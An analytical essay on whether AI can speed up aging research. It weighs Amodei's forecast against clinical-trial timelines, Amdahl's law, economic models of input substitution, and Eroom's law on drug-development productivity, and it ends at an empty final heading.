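# Whether AI can compress decades of aging research into years

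## The forecast, and the steps from an idea about aging to a proven treatment

Aging research studies why organisms decline as they grow older and whether treatment can slow or reverse the decline. Its two main measures are lifespan, which is how long an organism lives, and healthspan, which is how long it lives free of serious disease and disability. An aging drug would act on aging itself and so delay many diseases at once, but no regulator has yet approved one for people. Some leaders of AI companies now forecast that AI will bring such treatments within years. Many biologists, physicians and drug developers respond that progress is limited much more by the time organisms take to age and human trials take to run than by a shortage of clever people.

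### Amodei's forecast

Most of the argument concerns Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei worked in biology and neuroscience and is now chief executive of Anthropic, which builds and sells AI models. He predicts that AI will compress the progress human biologists would have made over the next 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10 years. The results he lists include the end of most cancer, the prevention of Alzheimer's disease, and a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150 years. He admits that he did not use a rigorous method to make the list.

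The 5 to 10 years begin when "powerful AI" exists, not in 2024. Amodei defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, works on its own for days or weeks, directs people and laboratory equipment through a computer, and runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. If it came in 2026, the whole list would come true between about 2031 and 2036.

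His later statements are less clear about when the countdown starts. At Davos in January 2025, he called a doubled lifespan "not at all crazy" and perhaps five to ten years off if AI speeds the work (PYMNTS, *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*). In November 2026, according to *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026), he told investors in Anthropic's share offering that AI could cure cancer within a decade. A forecast of ten years from the day he speaks is a stronger claim than ten years from an invention with no fixed date, unless he thinks the invention is already here.

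The figure of 150 extrapolates from the twentieth century, when life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 years. Amodei regards another doubling, in a compressed twenty-first century, as "on trend". Repeating the earlier rise would fall short of 150, since multiplying 75 by the same ratio gives 141 and adding the same 35 years gives 110. Economics from the Top Down's *The Human Lifespan Probably has an Upper Limit* (2026) instead extends the global average, which gained about a quarter of a year with each calendar year. At that rate, life expectancy would reach 91 by 2100 and 150 only in the middle of the twenty-fourth century.

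A deeper problem with the trend, which Amodei concedes, is that last century's gain came mostly from preventing early deaths, many of them in childhood, while slowing aging will take quite different treatments. In a footnote, he trusts the trend anyway because smooth trends in complicated things are always made up of very different components. He also cites drugs that lengthen maximum lifespan in rats by 25 to 50%, and turtles that live 200 years. These are decent reasons to think that no law of nature fixes lifespan, but they don't show how soon human lifespan could be extended.

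### Why ten times faster, and why not a hundred

Amodei estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring living things or intervening in them. His examples include cheap genome sequencing, CRISPR gene editing, and CAR-T therapy, which reprograms a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. The same researchers often make several such discoveries, which suggests to him that they come from skill rather than long blind search. Some also came late. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to use it for gene editing. He also thinks most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so a large enough workforce could pursue many at once. He infers that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

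The CRISPR story is good evidence for a claim about discovery but weaker evidence for one about medicine. Researchers showed in 2012 that CRISPR could cut DNA at a chosen place, and regulators approved the first treatment based on it in late 2023, eleven years later. Amodei's cases are also all successes, so they are a poor guide to how many equally clever ideas failed when tried.

He does not think that intelligence is enough by itself. Economists speak of marginal returns, the extra output from one more unit of an input, and Amodei asks what holds progress back once intelligence is no longer scarce. He names five things:

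- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace and many experiments have to follow one another;
- missing data, which no amount of reasoning replaces;
- complexity, in systems too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead;
- constraints from humans, such as the legal requirements on clinical trials;
- physical laws.

He thinks the most important limits in biology are speed, data and complexity, with human constraints entering at the trial stage. He expects intelligence to overcome many of these limits in time, for example through new cell experiments that can replace animal experiments.

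The limits are also why Amodei stops at a factor of about ten. A serial cycle is one round of experiment and learning that must end before the next can begin. Each cycle includes time set by biology or by waiting for outcomes, which faster thinking does not shorten. A project of five serial cycles with two years of waiting in each lasts ten years even if the thinking takes no time. More laboratories raise throughput (how many experiments run per year) but do not reduce latency (how long one experiment takes). So he can consistently find 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years conceivable while doubting that anyone could get 100 years of progress in one. But the forecast for aging depends on how many serial cycles an aging drug needs and how long each one lasts, which his position leaves open.

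### From a target to an approved drug

A drug project usually begins with a target, a molecule in the body, most often a protein, whose activity a drug can usefully raise or lower. Finding the target can take years. *Building the Drug Discovery Engine of the Future with AI-Empowered Nodal Biology* (Greka, 2026) describes a family with an inherited kidney disease caused by a single wrong letter of DNA. Even though Greka's team knew the mutation, they needed more than five years to find the right target, a "cargo receptor" that traps a toxic protein inside cells. A drug candidate then followed unusually fast, with the help of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

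Once researchers have a target, chemists search for a compound that acts on it, refine the compound, and test it in cells and animals for toxicity and dose. Three phases of human trials follow. In Phase I, a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, take the drug so that researchers can check its safety. Phase II looks for the first evidence of benefit, typically in no more than a few hundred patients. Phase III compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. A regulator then reviews the results.

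Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives success rates from Phase I onward for 2014 to 2023. The trade association BIO and its partners published average durations for the same steps in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors* (2021). The usual figures for the laboratory steps come from Paul and colleagues' *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010).

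| Step | Typical duration | Share that pass | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the target | No standard figure; over five years in the kidney case | No reliable figure | Greka |
| Finding and refining a molecule | 4.5 years | About 51% | Paul and colleagues |
| Formal safety tests in cells and animals | 1 year | 69% | Paul and colleagues |
| Phase I | 2.3 years | 47% | BIO; Norstella |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | 28% | BIO; Norstella |
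| Phase III | 3.3 years | 55% | BIO; Norstella |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | 92% | BIO; Norstella |

Multiplying the last four pass rates gives 6.7%, so about fifteen drugs enter Phase I for each one that reaches the market. Greka gives a higher rate, 13%, and says it has not changed for decades. But the industry's own data series suggests a decline. Chancellor (2024) traces the common benchmark of roughly 10% to a 2014 article that put the rate at 10.4%.

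Clinical development has recently been taking longer. IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) gives a median of 10 years for 2025, which matches the longest point of the past decade, according to *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026). Slow patient enrolment is part of the cause, as are the gaps between trials, which lengthened by three months according to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). Biology doesn't fix the length of these gaps, during which companies plan, raise money and wait for permission.

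Delay and failure are separate problems, and AI could reduce one without reducing the other. If a perfect model of human disease let companies drop every drug that would have failed in Phase II, the chance of approval from Phase I would rise from 6.7% to about 24%, but each successful drug would still take as long as before. The time saved would come from avoiding failed attempts, since a company that learns in Phase II that its idea was wrong has spent close to six years in human trials and must begin again. Better predictive validity (how well results in a cell culture or a mouse predict results in people) therefore reduces the number of successive attempts, but not the length of each one.

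### Why aging is the slow case

Researchers can find out within weeks whether an antibiotic works, because infected patients soon recover or fail to. Testing an aging drug takes much longer. Niko McCarty notes in *Levers for Biological Progress* that the gut bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes and a human cell about once a day, while aging unfolds over an entire lifespan. An adult's yearly risk of death doubles roughly every eight years, so healthy middle-aged people, who might gain most from an aging drug, seldom die during a trial. Researchers who count deaths among them need either many participants or many years.

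Medicine often avoids such waits by using a surrogate endpoint, a measurement accepted in a trial in place of the outcome patients care about. Regulators accept lower blood pressure as a stand-in for fewer strokes because many earlier trials linked the two. For aging, the best-known candidates are aging clocks, statistical models that estimate biological age from molecular measurements such as chemical marks on DNA. Amodei guesses that reliable biomarkers of aging may be the most important thing the field lacks, and says they must be "non-Goodhart-able". The word refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. A drug might lower a clock's reading without extending anyone's life. Checking this requires at least one long trial of the kind the clock was meant to replace.

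Amodei argues that much of the slowness of trials comes from having to measure drugs that barely work. A drug with a large effect moves faster, as when regulators cleared the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months. At about a year per drug, "a few tries" would fit inside his window. This is a fair point for many diseases, but the vaccines are an awkward model for aging because unvaccinated participants began to fall ill within weeks during the pandemic. A large effect lets researchers use fewer participants and wait less time, but it does not make deaths that are thirty years away happen sooner.

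### What "compress" can mean

Compressing decades of aging research can mean discovering good targets and molecules sooner. Amodei's reasons, which involve tools, skill and parallel work, mainly concern this kind of discovery. If he is right only about discovery, scientists will have many promising candidates within a few years of powerful AI, but no one will yet know which of them slow aging in people.

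The forecast needs shorter clinical trials as well as more drug candidates. At the current median of ten years, a drug that entered its first human trial on the day powerful AI arrived would finish clinical development just as the longer of Amodei's two windows closed. An AI-designed drug would enter trials later, because someone has to find and test it first.

Nobody can directly observe much longer lives within ten years, because a person of 80 who takes a perfect treatment will only be 90 by then. Amodei grants in another footnote that people might have doubled the human lifespan within the 5 to 10 years and not yet know it. Statisticians can partly get around this because they calculate life expectancy from the current year's death rates. A constant yearly risk of death of 1 in 150, roughly that of an American in their mid-fifties today, gives an average life of 150 years. If old people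 on a new drug began to die at that rate, the change would show within a few years. Predicting an average life of 150 years from that would still mean assuming that the drug keeps working in people aged 110 and 130, which can't yet be checked because nobody is 130.

### The main positions in late 2026

AI systems already do some important scientific work. Anthropic's model Claude found a molecular machine that may be a new gene-editing mechanism, according to Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*. According to an MIT Technology Review article summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Pfizer uses AI to summarise thousands of drug safety reports and has built its own generative model, but Isomorphic Labs, Google's AI drug company, has yet to begin a human trial.

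Amodei argues that intelligence is the scarce input and that it will eventually overcome most of the other limits. McCarty thinks the bottleneck is slow laboratory experiments, while Ruxandra Teslo, who writes about clinical trials, thinks it is human testing. Economists who build weak-link models expect total output to stay close to the pace of the slowest input, however plentiful the others become. Greka sees finding targets as the constraint and far more data on how human cells respond to disturbances as the remedy. Shrivastav reports in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* that drug executives say AI cannot bypass trials and approval; Pfizer's chief scientific officer, Chris Boshoff, sees real but gradual gains. The AI critic Gary Marcus argues in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (2026) that cancer is more than one disease and will take more than a decade to eradicate.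 According to Economics from the Top Down, people are unlikely to live to 150 however fast research moves, because the human lifespan probably has an upper limit.

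## Economic models of research with one very fast input

Long before the dispute about aging, computer engineers asked how much faster a whole job runs when one part becomes very fast. Growth economists now apply much the same arithmetic to AI, and their answers range from a gain of a few percent to explosive growth. Most of the gap comes from one number that measures how easily a fast input can replace a slow one.

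### Amdahl's law and a 20-year project

Amdahl (1967) argued against building computers from many processors working in parallel. About 40% of the instructions in ordinary computing jobs moved and organised data, and this work seemed to have to run in sequence. Amdahl thought a designer might halve it but probably couldn't cut it to a third. The whole job would therefore run at most five to seven times faster, however many processors shared the rest of the work.

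Amdahl printed no equations. The formula that now carries the name, which Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, sets out, comes to this when written in terms of time:

total time = compressible time ÷ speed-up factor + fixed time

If a team speeds up the compressible part of a job a millionfold, that part takes almost no time, but the fixed part takes as long as before. The speedup therefore can't exceed the old total time divided by the fixed time. If a quarter of the original time is fixed, the job can be done at most four times faster.

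In a hypothetical 20-year aging research project, AI makes the thinking 100 times faster, and robots make the handling of cells, animals and samples 25 times faster.

| Part of the project | Years before | Speed-up factor | Years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking and paperwork | 6 | 100 | 0.06 |
| Handling | 4 | 25 | 0.16 |
| Fixed time | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 20 | about 2 | 10.22 |

Infinitely fast thinking and handling would save only another eleven weeks. Cutting the fixed time from ten years to two would shorten the project to 2.22 years, making it nine times faster than it was originally. The tenfold compression in Amodei's forecast would require less than 1.8 years of fixed time.

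How to shorten ten years of fixed time depends on what the years consist of. They could be one ten-year human trial or five two-year mouse experiments run one after another. Better ideas might make four of the mouse experiments unnecessary, but they shorten the human trial only if they lead to a drug whose effect is large enough to show early.

### How easily one input replaces another

Amdahl's law is one case of a formula that economists use for production with two inputs:

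Y = [a·X^r + (1 − a)·Z^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, which for research means progress per year. X and Z are the amounts of the two inputs, a is the weight on X, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. If X becomes 1% cheaper relative to Z, buyers raise the ratio of X to Z by σ percent. Economists call the formula a constant-elasticity production function because σ is the same at every ratio of X to Z.

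When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one makes up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and adding more of one raises output only up to a ceiling. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, X^a·Z^(1 − a), which has no ceiling. When σ is 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, so extra units of one add nothing without matching units of the other.

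If σ is one half, r is −1 and the formula becomes:

Y = 1 ÷ [a/X + (1 − a)/Z]

Let X be the speed of the compressible work and keep Z at 1. Then a/X is the compressible share of the project divided by the speed-up factor, and 1 − a is the fixed share, as in Amdahl's law. An elasticity of zero is more pessimistic, because extra speed in thinking would not shorten the project. This happens when two jobs run in parallel and the project finishes only when the later one does. When the jobs run in sequence, time saved on thinking still shortens the project.

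The economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive the ceiling for any elasticity below 1. If an input that accounts for a share s of all costs becomes unlimited, output rises by a factor of [1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ)). Their formula gives these ceilings:

| Share of the unlimited input | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software in the US economy) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
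| One third (all cognitive work in the US economy) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| One half (as in the 20-year project) | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

Two people who agree on how capable AI will become and how much of the work it will do can therefore predict results that differ by a factor of hundreds.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

In the 20-year project, the marginal returns to intelligence fall quickly. Doubling the speed of thought from today's level saves three years, while doubling it from 100 to 200 times today's level saves eleven days.

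In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) uses Amodei's phrase and derives a value for the quantity it describes. (Jones and Tonetti's Jones is Charles Jones, a different economist.) When machines improve slightly, the pace of research rises by the percentage improvement multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on machines. That share is at most about a third in rich countries, so making machines 1% better speeds up research by at most about a third of 1%. The gain from each further 1% shrinks as machines improve.

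With the elasticity at one half, making machines infinitely good at all the tasks they now do would make research 2.25 times as fast. The table above gives 1.5 for the same share and elasticity. The first figure is higher because Benjamin Jones lets a laboratory spend its savings from the mach-done tasks on its other tasks. A laboratory could realistically use those savings to buy more mice, but the mice wouldn't age any faster, so the lower figure seems the better guide where the slow input is time.

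The range of tasks that AI can do matters more than how well it does them. If AI took over a quarter of the research tasks that people do today, and machines became infinitely good at everything they did, research would go four times faster. If AI took over 90% of them, research would go 225 times faster. A tenfold gain requires AI to take over about half of the tasks, however capable it is.

All these figures are based on an assumed elasticity of one half. The best direct support comes from an earlier study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, who estimated the elasticity separately for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found about one half for the typical field. But they measured how the abilities of different people combine in a team, so the result may not apply to people and machines. The history of drug development at least fits a low elasticity, since the number of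 new drugs per dollar of research fell for decades (Eroom's law) while computing became vastly cheaper.

Mathematics has almost no fixed time, so Amdahl's law barely limits how much AI can speed it up. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). They needed no physical experiment. The proof was released as code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The only equivalent check for an aging drug is to give it to animals or people and wait. The proof is strong evidence that AI can shorten the six years of thinking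 in the example, but almost no evidence that it can shorten the other ten.

### Weak links in the whole economy

Jones and Tonetti apply the same logic to national output. In their model, output requires many tasks, all of them essential. People or machines can do each task, and firms switch to machines when machines become cheaper. The model builds on economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory. The name comes from the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, as Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) recounts.

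The data are official US figures on output, capital and labour for private business (1950–2023), agriculture (1950–2021), and computers, motor vehicles, retail and software (1987–2017). No statistical office counts how many tasks machines have taken over, so Jones and Tonetti had OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI system, list the essential tasks in each sector and judge which ones machines did in each decade. By that count, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

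They call this their "heroic measurement" and conclude from it that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If the true rate of automation was half what the AI system estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

The paper sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, the average in a survey of studies on how easily capital replaces labour, though it also cites recent estimates of 0.4 to 0.7. As further evidence, it cites the share of US business income that goes to computers, which has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even as computing power grew enormously. If computers could easily replace other inputs, firms would have bought so many more of them that the share would have risen.

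On these assumptions, unlimited software would add little to output. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so infinite productivity in everything it does would raise output by 2% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by about 1% at 0.3. Infinite productivity in all cognitive work, an estimated third of the economy, would raise output by about 19% at an elasticity of 0.3.

Those calculations freeze the set of tasks that machines do. In the full simulation, automation produces new ideas and the ideas make further automation possible. Jones and Tonetti run it at two speeds:

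- If machines go on improving as they have across private business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% above its old trend.
- If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

The estimates are still changing. In Charles Jones's May 2026 slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, growth reaches 13% in the fast scenario.

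The model's ceiling formula applies to aging research, with fixed time as the input that stays scarce, but its growth forecasts are not forecasts of medical progress. The weak links in the model are tasks that people perform, and they are weak because people improve slowly, by an assumed 0.5% a year. None of the tasks consists of waiting. National output also misses most of the value of extra healthy years, and Conversable Economist suggests that AI's gains in health could matter more than its effect on growth. A forecast of 2.5% growth therefore doesn't imply slow medical progress, and infinite income by 2060 would not mean a cure for aging.

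### If AI takes over the weak links

Critics of the model mostly accept the formula and dispute which tasks will stay slow. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model spreads new ideas across all tasks by a fixed rule, whereas real companies would aim their research at whatever was holding them back. Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers firms could increase much faster than the number of people. The blog Bayesian Investor predicts robots with general human skills around 2030 and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. On that view, the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) formalises a version of this for AI research, with tasks that remain complements but a share of human-only tasks that shrinks as technology improves.

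Historical evidence supports the critics on this point. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if firms had kept improving their machines after 1950 but had never put them to new tasks, at least 87% of the productivity growth in private business since then would not have happened. Growth came mostly from removing weak links, which also causes the explosion in their own fast scenario.

In an aging laboratory, though, only some of the work can be automated. AI and robots already do the thinking and handling in the 20-year project, and perfecting them would save only the eleven weeks those tasks still take. The ten years of fixed time involve no labor for a machine to take over, so AI can shorten them only by discovering something, such as a reliable surrogate endpoint.

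MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is more optimistic and does allow for physical experiments. Its model defines research effort as C^0.7·P^0.3, where C is thinking and P is physical labour and equipment. The 0.7 is the share of research spending that goes on labour. Because the model assumes some work is duplicated, a hundredfold rise in effort speeds up research only about thirtyfold. If physical labour and equipment stay constant, about 80 times as much thinking makes progress ten times faster, at least until new ideas become harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect far more growth than that, with the thinking done by AI increasing at least ten-billion-fold in the decade after it matches human researchers.

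But C^0.7·P^0.3 is the Cobb-Douglas function, which has an elasticity of 1. If the elasticity is one half instead, with the same share and penalty, unlimited thinking makes progress at most 2.5 times faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite spending data for the 0.7 but assume the elasticity. In a footnote, they try a different model, in which more and more of the remaining work must be done in series, and concede that the case for a tenfold acceleration "no longer seems clear".

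Their century of progress in a decade is an average over all fields, so it doesn't imply a tenfold acceleration in medicine. They think it could happen even if medicine made no progress, and they list drug development among the fields where slow experiments would make the acceleration less dramatic.

### Replacing the slow input in the long run

Inputs that are complements in the short run often become easier to replace over time. A factory built to run on oil can't switch to electricity tomorrow, but its owners can rebuild it to do so over twenty years. Similarly, the elasticity of 0.3 in Jones and Tonetti applies only while machines do the same tasks. When firms can reassign tasks, they can replace people with machines more easily than 0.3 implies.

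There is little evidence for research itself. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from four AI companies between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how easily researchers and the computing power used for experiments can replace each other. When they counted raw computing power, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which makes the two good substitutes. When they counted how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, it was about zero, which means the two can barely replace each other. Both estimates come from the same 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu say it isn't obvious which version is right. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes the research group Epoch, which knew of no good estimate.

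In aging research, the most promising replacement for waiting is a surrogate endpoint. Suppose a reliable one would cut the fixed time in the 20-year project from ten years to two. Researchers would first have to validate it by following one group of patients for the full ten years, perhaps in the trial that tests the first drug. That project would take 10.22 years, and each later one would take 2.22. Five projects in a row would then take about 19 years, down from 100.

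This would be an enormous acceleration but would come too late for Amodei's forecast. Even the first project would still be unfinished after ten years, the longer of the two windows. MacAskill and Moorhouse remark that fixed lags of a few years would delay, but not prevent, a century of progress in a decade. That is right if the lag occurs once, but if the surrogate fails and each of the five projects needs its own ten-year wait, the lags add up to fifty years.

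Amdahl acknowledged that engineers had overcome one bottleneck after another and that it is hard to foresee how they will overcome the next. People who expect waiting to remain the bottleneck in aging research permanently should probably be as cautious, though their prediction is more plausible over five or ten years.

### Testing many candidates at once

Gustafson pointed out that people who get a bigger computer rarely use it to run the same problem. At Sandia National Laboratories, three programs on 1,024 processors achieved speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021, although 0.4 to 0.8% of the work was serial and Amdahl's formula gives a maximum of about 200. The team had made the problems larger to fill the machine, which did about a thousand times as much work in the same time but would not have finished the original, smaller problems a thousand times sooner.

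Throughput can nevertheless save years when most attempts fail. Suppose each candidate drug has a 10% chance of working and each test takes ten years. A team that tests one candidate at a time needs ten tests on average, or a century. A team that tests 22 at once has a 90% chance of at least one success in the first decade, because the chance that all 22 fail is 0.9^22, or about 10%. Testing in parallel therefore usually shortens the search from a century to a decade, which is Amodei's factor of ten, even though each test still takes ten years.

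This is the best case for compressing research without speeding up the biology itself, and it still holds at a lower success rate. If 6.7% of drugs that enter Phase I win approval, as they do now, the team needs 34 candidates for the same 90% chance of at least one approval. However, that rate comes from drugs for ordinary diseases, and no one knows the rate for aging drugs because none has yet succeeded.

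The calculation also assumes that the candidates fail independently. All 22 might instead rest on one theory of aging that has a 50% chance of being right. If each drug has a 20% chance of working when the theory is right and none when it is wrong, each still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success drops from 90% to just under 50%. A thousand more drugs based on the same theory would not raise it above 50%. If the 22 candidates rest on eleven unrelated theories with the same odds, two drugs to each, the chance is 89%. AI would therefore help most by proposing different theories, and much less by designing many molecules for one theory. The failures would still be linked if every theory depended on the same unreliable mouse experiments.

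The simple sum leaves out two problems with parallel testing. Twenty-two trials need 22 groups of participants, and slow enrolment already delays drug development. Running more trials also produces more false successes. If each trial has the usual 2.5% chance of making a useless drug look good, there is a 43% chance that at least one of 22 useless drugs will appear to work. Guarding against this requires a stricter standard of proof, which means larger trials or a second round of testing.

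Doubling lifespan would probably take more than one success. Benjamin Jones notes that people depend on many organs, any of which can fail, so living much longer requires progress against cancer, heart disease, dementia and many other conditions. If five separate problems each have a 90% chance of being solved in the first cycle, the chance of solving all five is 59%. The solutions would also have to work together in the same patient. Researchers could try to save a cycle by testing combinations from the start, but 22 candidates make 26,334 sets of five. In practice, they would first have to learn which drugs work alone, then test combinations in a second cycle.

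## What the record of drug development shows, before AI and since

Between 1950 and 2010, chemists and biologists gained tools that made some parts of drug research tens to billions of times faster or cheaper. Yet by 2010, companies were spending about a hundred times as much on each new drug as they had in 1950, after adjusting for inflation.

### Eroom's law

Jack Scannell, who studies the economics of drug research, measured this decline with three colleagues in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012). They divided the number of new drugs the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved each year by the industry's research spending in billions of inflation-adjusted dollars. The result halved about every nine years, and allowing for a delay of several years between spending and approval made little difference. They called the trend Eroom's law, "Moore" spelled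 backwards, after Moore's law, which describes the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

Over much the same decades, the tools of drug research improved roughly as fast as computer chips, and DNA sequencing improved even faster, as Scannell notes in a later essay for the OECD. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) lists some of the gains. The number of drug-like molecules one chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold through the 1980s and 1990s. Sequencing became more than a billion times faster after the 1970s. The labour needed to work out a protein's shape with X-rays fell more than a thousandfold, and the cost of testing a library of compounds against a protein fell tenfold after the mid-1990s.

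The tools may still have helped. Drugs might have become even more expensive without them, and a count of approvals gives a cure for hepatitis C the same weight as the tenth pill for high blood pressure. Eroom's law is also about drugs approved per dollar, whereas Amodei's forecast is about years. But approvals per year are hardly more encouraging, since they stayed roughly level for most of the period while spending rose about a hundredfold.

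Scannell and his colleagues proposed four causes. New drugs have to improve on a growing stock of good, cheap old ones. Regulators have become more cautious. Companies tended to add money and staff to their projects too readily. Researchers overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening would improve a drug's chances in people. The stock of old drugs should matter little for aging, where a new drug has no approved rival. The overestimate matters more, because people could easily repeat it with AI.

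Those who share Amodei's optimism can fairly reply that a sequencing machine only gives researchers more data to interpret, while AI might interpret the data much better than they can. Eroom's law is therefore good evidence against expecting much from speeding up a single step, but weak evidence about the effect of better judgement.

The decline in approvals per dollar stopped around 2010, and *Breaking Eroom's Law* (Ringel, Scannell and colleagues, 2020) found a modest rise after that. The FDA's drug centre approved about 24 new drugs a year in the 2000s and about 47 a year from 2015 to 2024. Scannell and Bosley attribute the early part of this recovery to rare diseases and cancer subtypes with a strong, simple genetic cause, for which researchers can build a laboratory model that closely matches the patient. One example is the kidney disease Greka studies, which is caused by a single wrong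 letter of DNA. Aging isn't caused by a single faulty gene, so aging researchers can't expect the same help.

### More researchers, fewer results from each

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues calculated the effective number of researchers in the US drug industry by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. That number rose about ninefold between 1970 and 2015, while new drugs per researcher fell about fivefold.

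"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures the years of life people gained as death rates from particular diseases fell. Years gained per published research paper halved about every 19 years for heart disease and every 11 years for breast cancer. For cancer as a whole, years gained per paper hardly declined, but years gained per clinical trial halved about every 12 years.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the effort Amodei's forecast requires. Suppose that productivity falls because researchers use up the easier ideas, and that the next 50 years of progress would lower it at the same rate as it fell from 1970 to 2015. By the end, each result would take nearly six times as much effort as it does today. Making that progress in five years would then require almost 60 times today's research effort.

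Millions of copies of powerful AI could easily supply 60 times as much thinking. But Bloom and his colleagues measured effort in money, and much of it pays for patients, clinics and animals. Nobody could recruit 60 times as many trial participants, so AI would have to learn far more from each one.

### Why better prediction can beat more candidates

Scannell and Bosley offer an explanation of Eroom's law in which predictive validity matters more than the speed of the tools. They treat drug research as a series of tests applied to a large pile of candidates, very few of which would work in people. Each test lets through some share of the good candidates and some share of the bad ones:

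good-to-bad ratio after a test = ratio before × (share of good that pass ÷ share of bad that pass)

The effect compounds over successive tests. Suppose a company starts with one good candidate for every 1,000 bad ones and applies three tests in a row. If each test passes half of the good candidates and 5% of the bad, the ratio of good to bad improves tenfold each time, and the company ends with one good candidate for every bad one. If each test passes 10% of the bad candidates instead, the ratio improves only fivefold each time, and the company ends with eight bad candidates for every good one.

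A single test can illustrate where these pass rates come from. Every candidate has a score on the test, such as how much it reduces scarring in mice, and a true value, which is how well it would work in people. Scannell and Bosley assume that scores and true values both follow a bell curve. They define the test's predictive validity as the correlation between the two, which is 1 if the test ranks candidates perfectly and 0 if it is useless. The company takes forward only the candidates with the highest scores, so screening more candidates allows it to accept the best in 10,000 rather than the best in 100.

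If one candidate in 100 is truly good, their formula gives these chances that a candidate the company takes forward is a good one:

| Candidates screened for each one taken forward | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% | 9% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 8% | 14% | 23% |
| 10,000 | 6% | 12% | 21% | 34% |

With a poor test, one with a correlation of 0.2, screening a hundred times as many candidates raises the chance from 3% to 6%. Improving the correlation from 0.2 to 0.3 does the same with no extra screening. This advantage shrinks when the test is better, and at a correlation of 0.4, screening ten times as many candidates helps about as much as a gain of 0.1. Scannell and Bosley find that a gain of 0.1 helps more than a tenfold increase in screening over much of the range they examined. They suspect that many drug researchers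 would regard a difference of 0.1 as too small to notice.

A very high score on a poor test mostly reflects luck or a peculiarity of the test. The best 1 in 100 candidates score on average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the best 1 in 10,000 score about 4.0 above it. If test scores have a correlation of 0.2 with true value in people, the selected candidates' average true value is only a fifth as far above the mean as their scores. Screening 100 times as many candidates for each one selected therefore raises that average from about 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, while a good candidate needs at least 2.3.

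Scannell and Bosley suggest why faster tools failed to make drugs cheaper. A laboratory model that predicts human results well soon leads to good treatments. Researchers then have less reason to use it and move on to diseases that remain uncured, often because the models for them are poor. As a result, the average validity of the models in use falls, and even a small drop can cancel a very large gain in speed. The low-technology decades of the mid-twentieth century fit this account, since doctors then tried few compounds but often observed the effects directly in patients.

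The model's arithmetic is sound, but applying it to history is conjecture. Nobody has measured how predictive validity changed between 1950 and 2010, and Scannell and Bosley say that estimates of it will be educated guesses at best.

### What the model implies for AI

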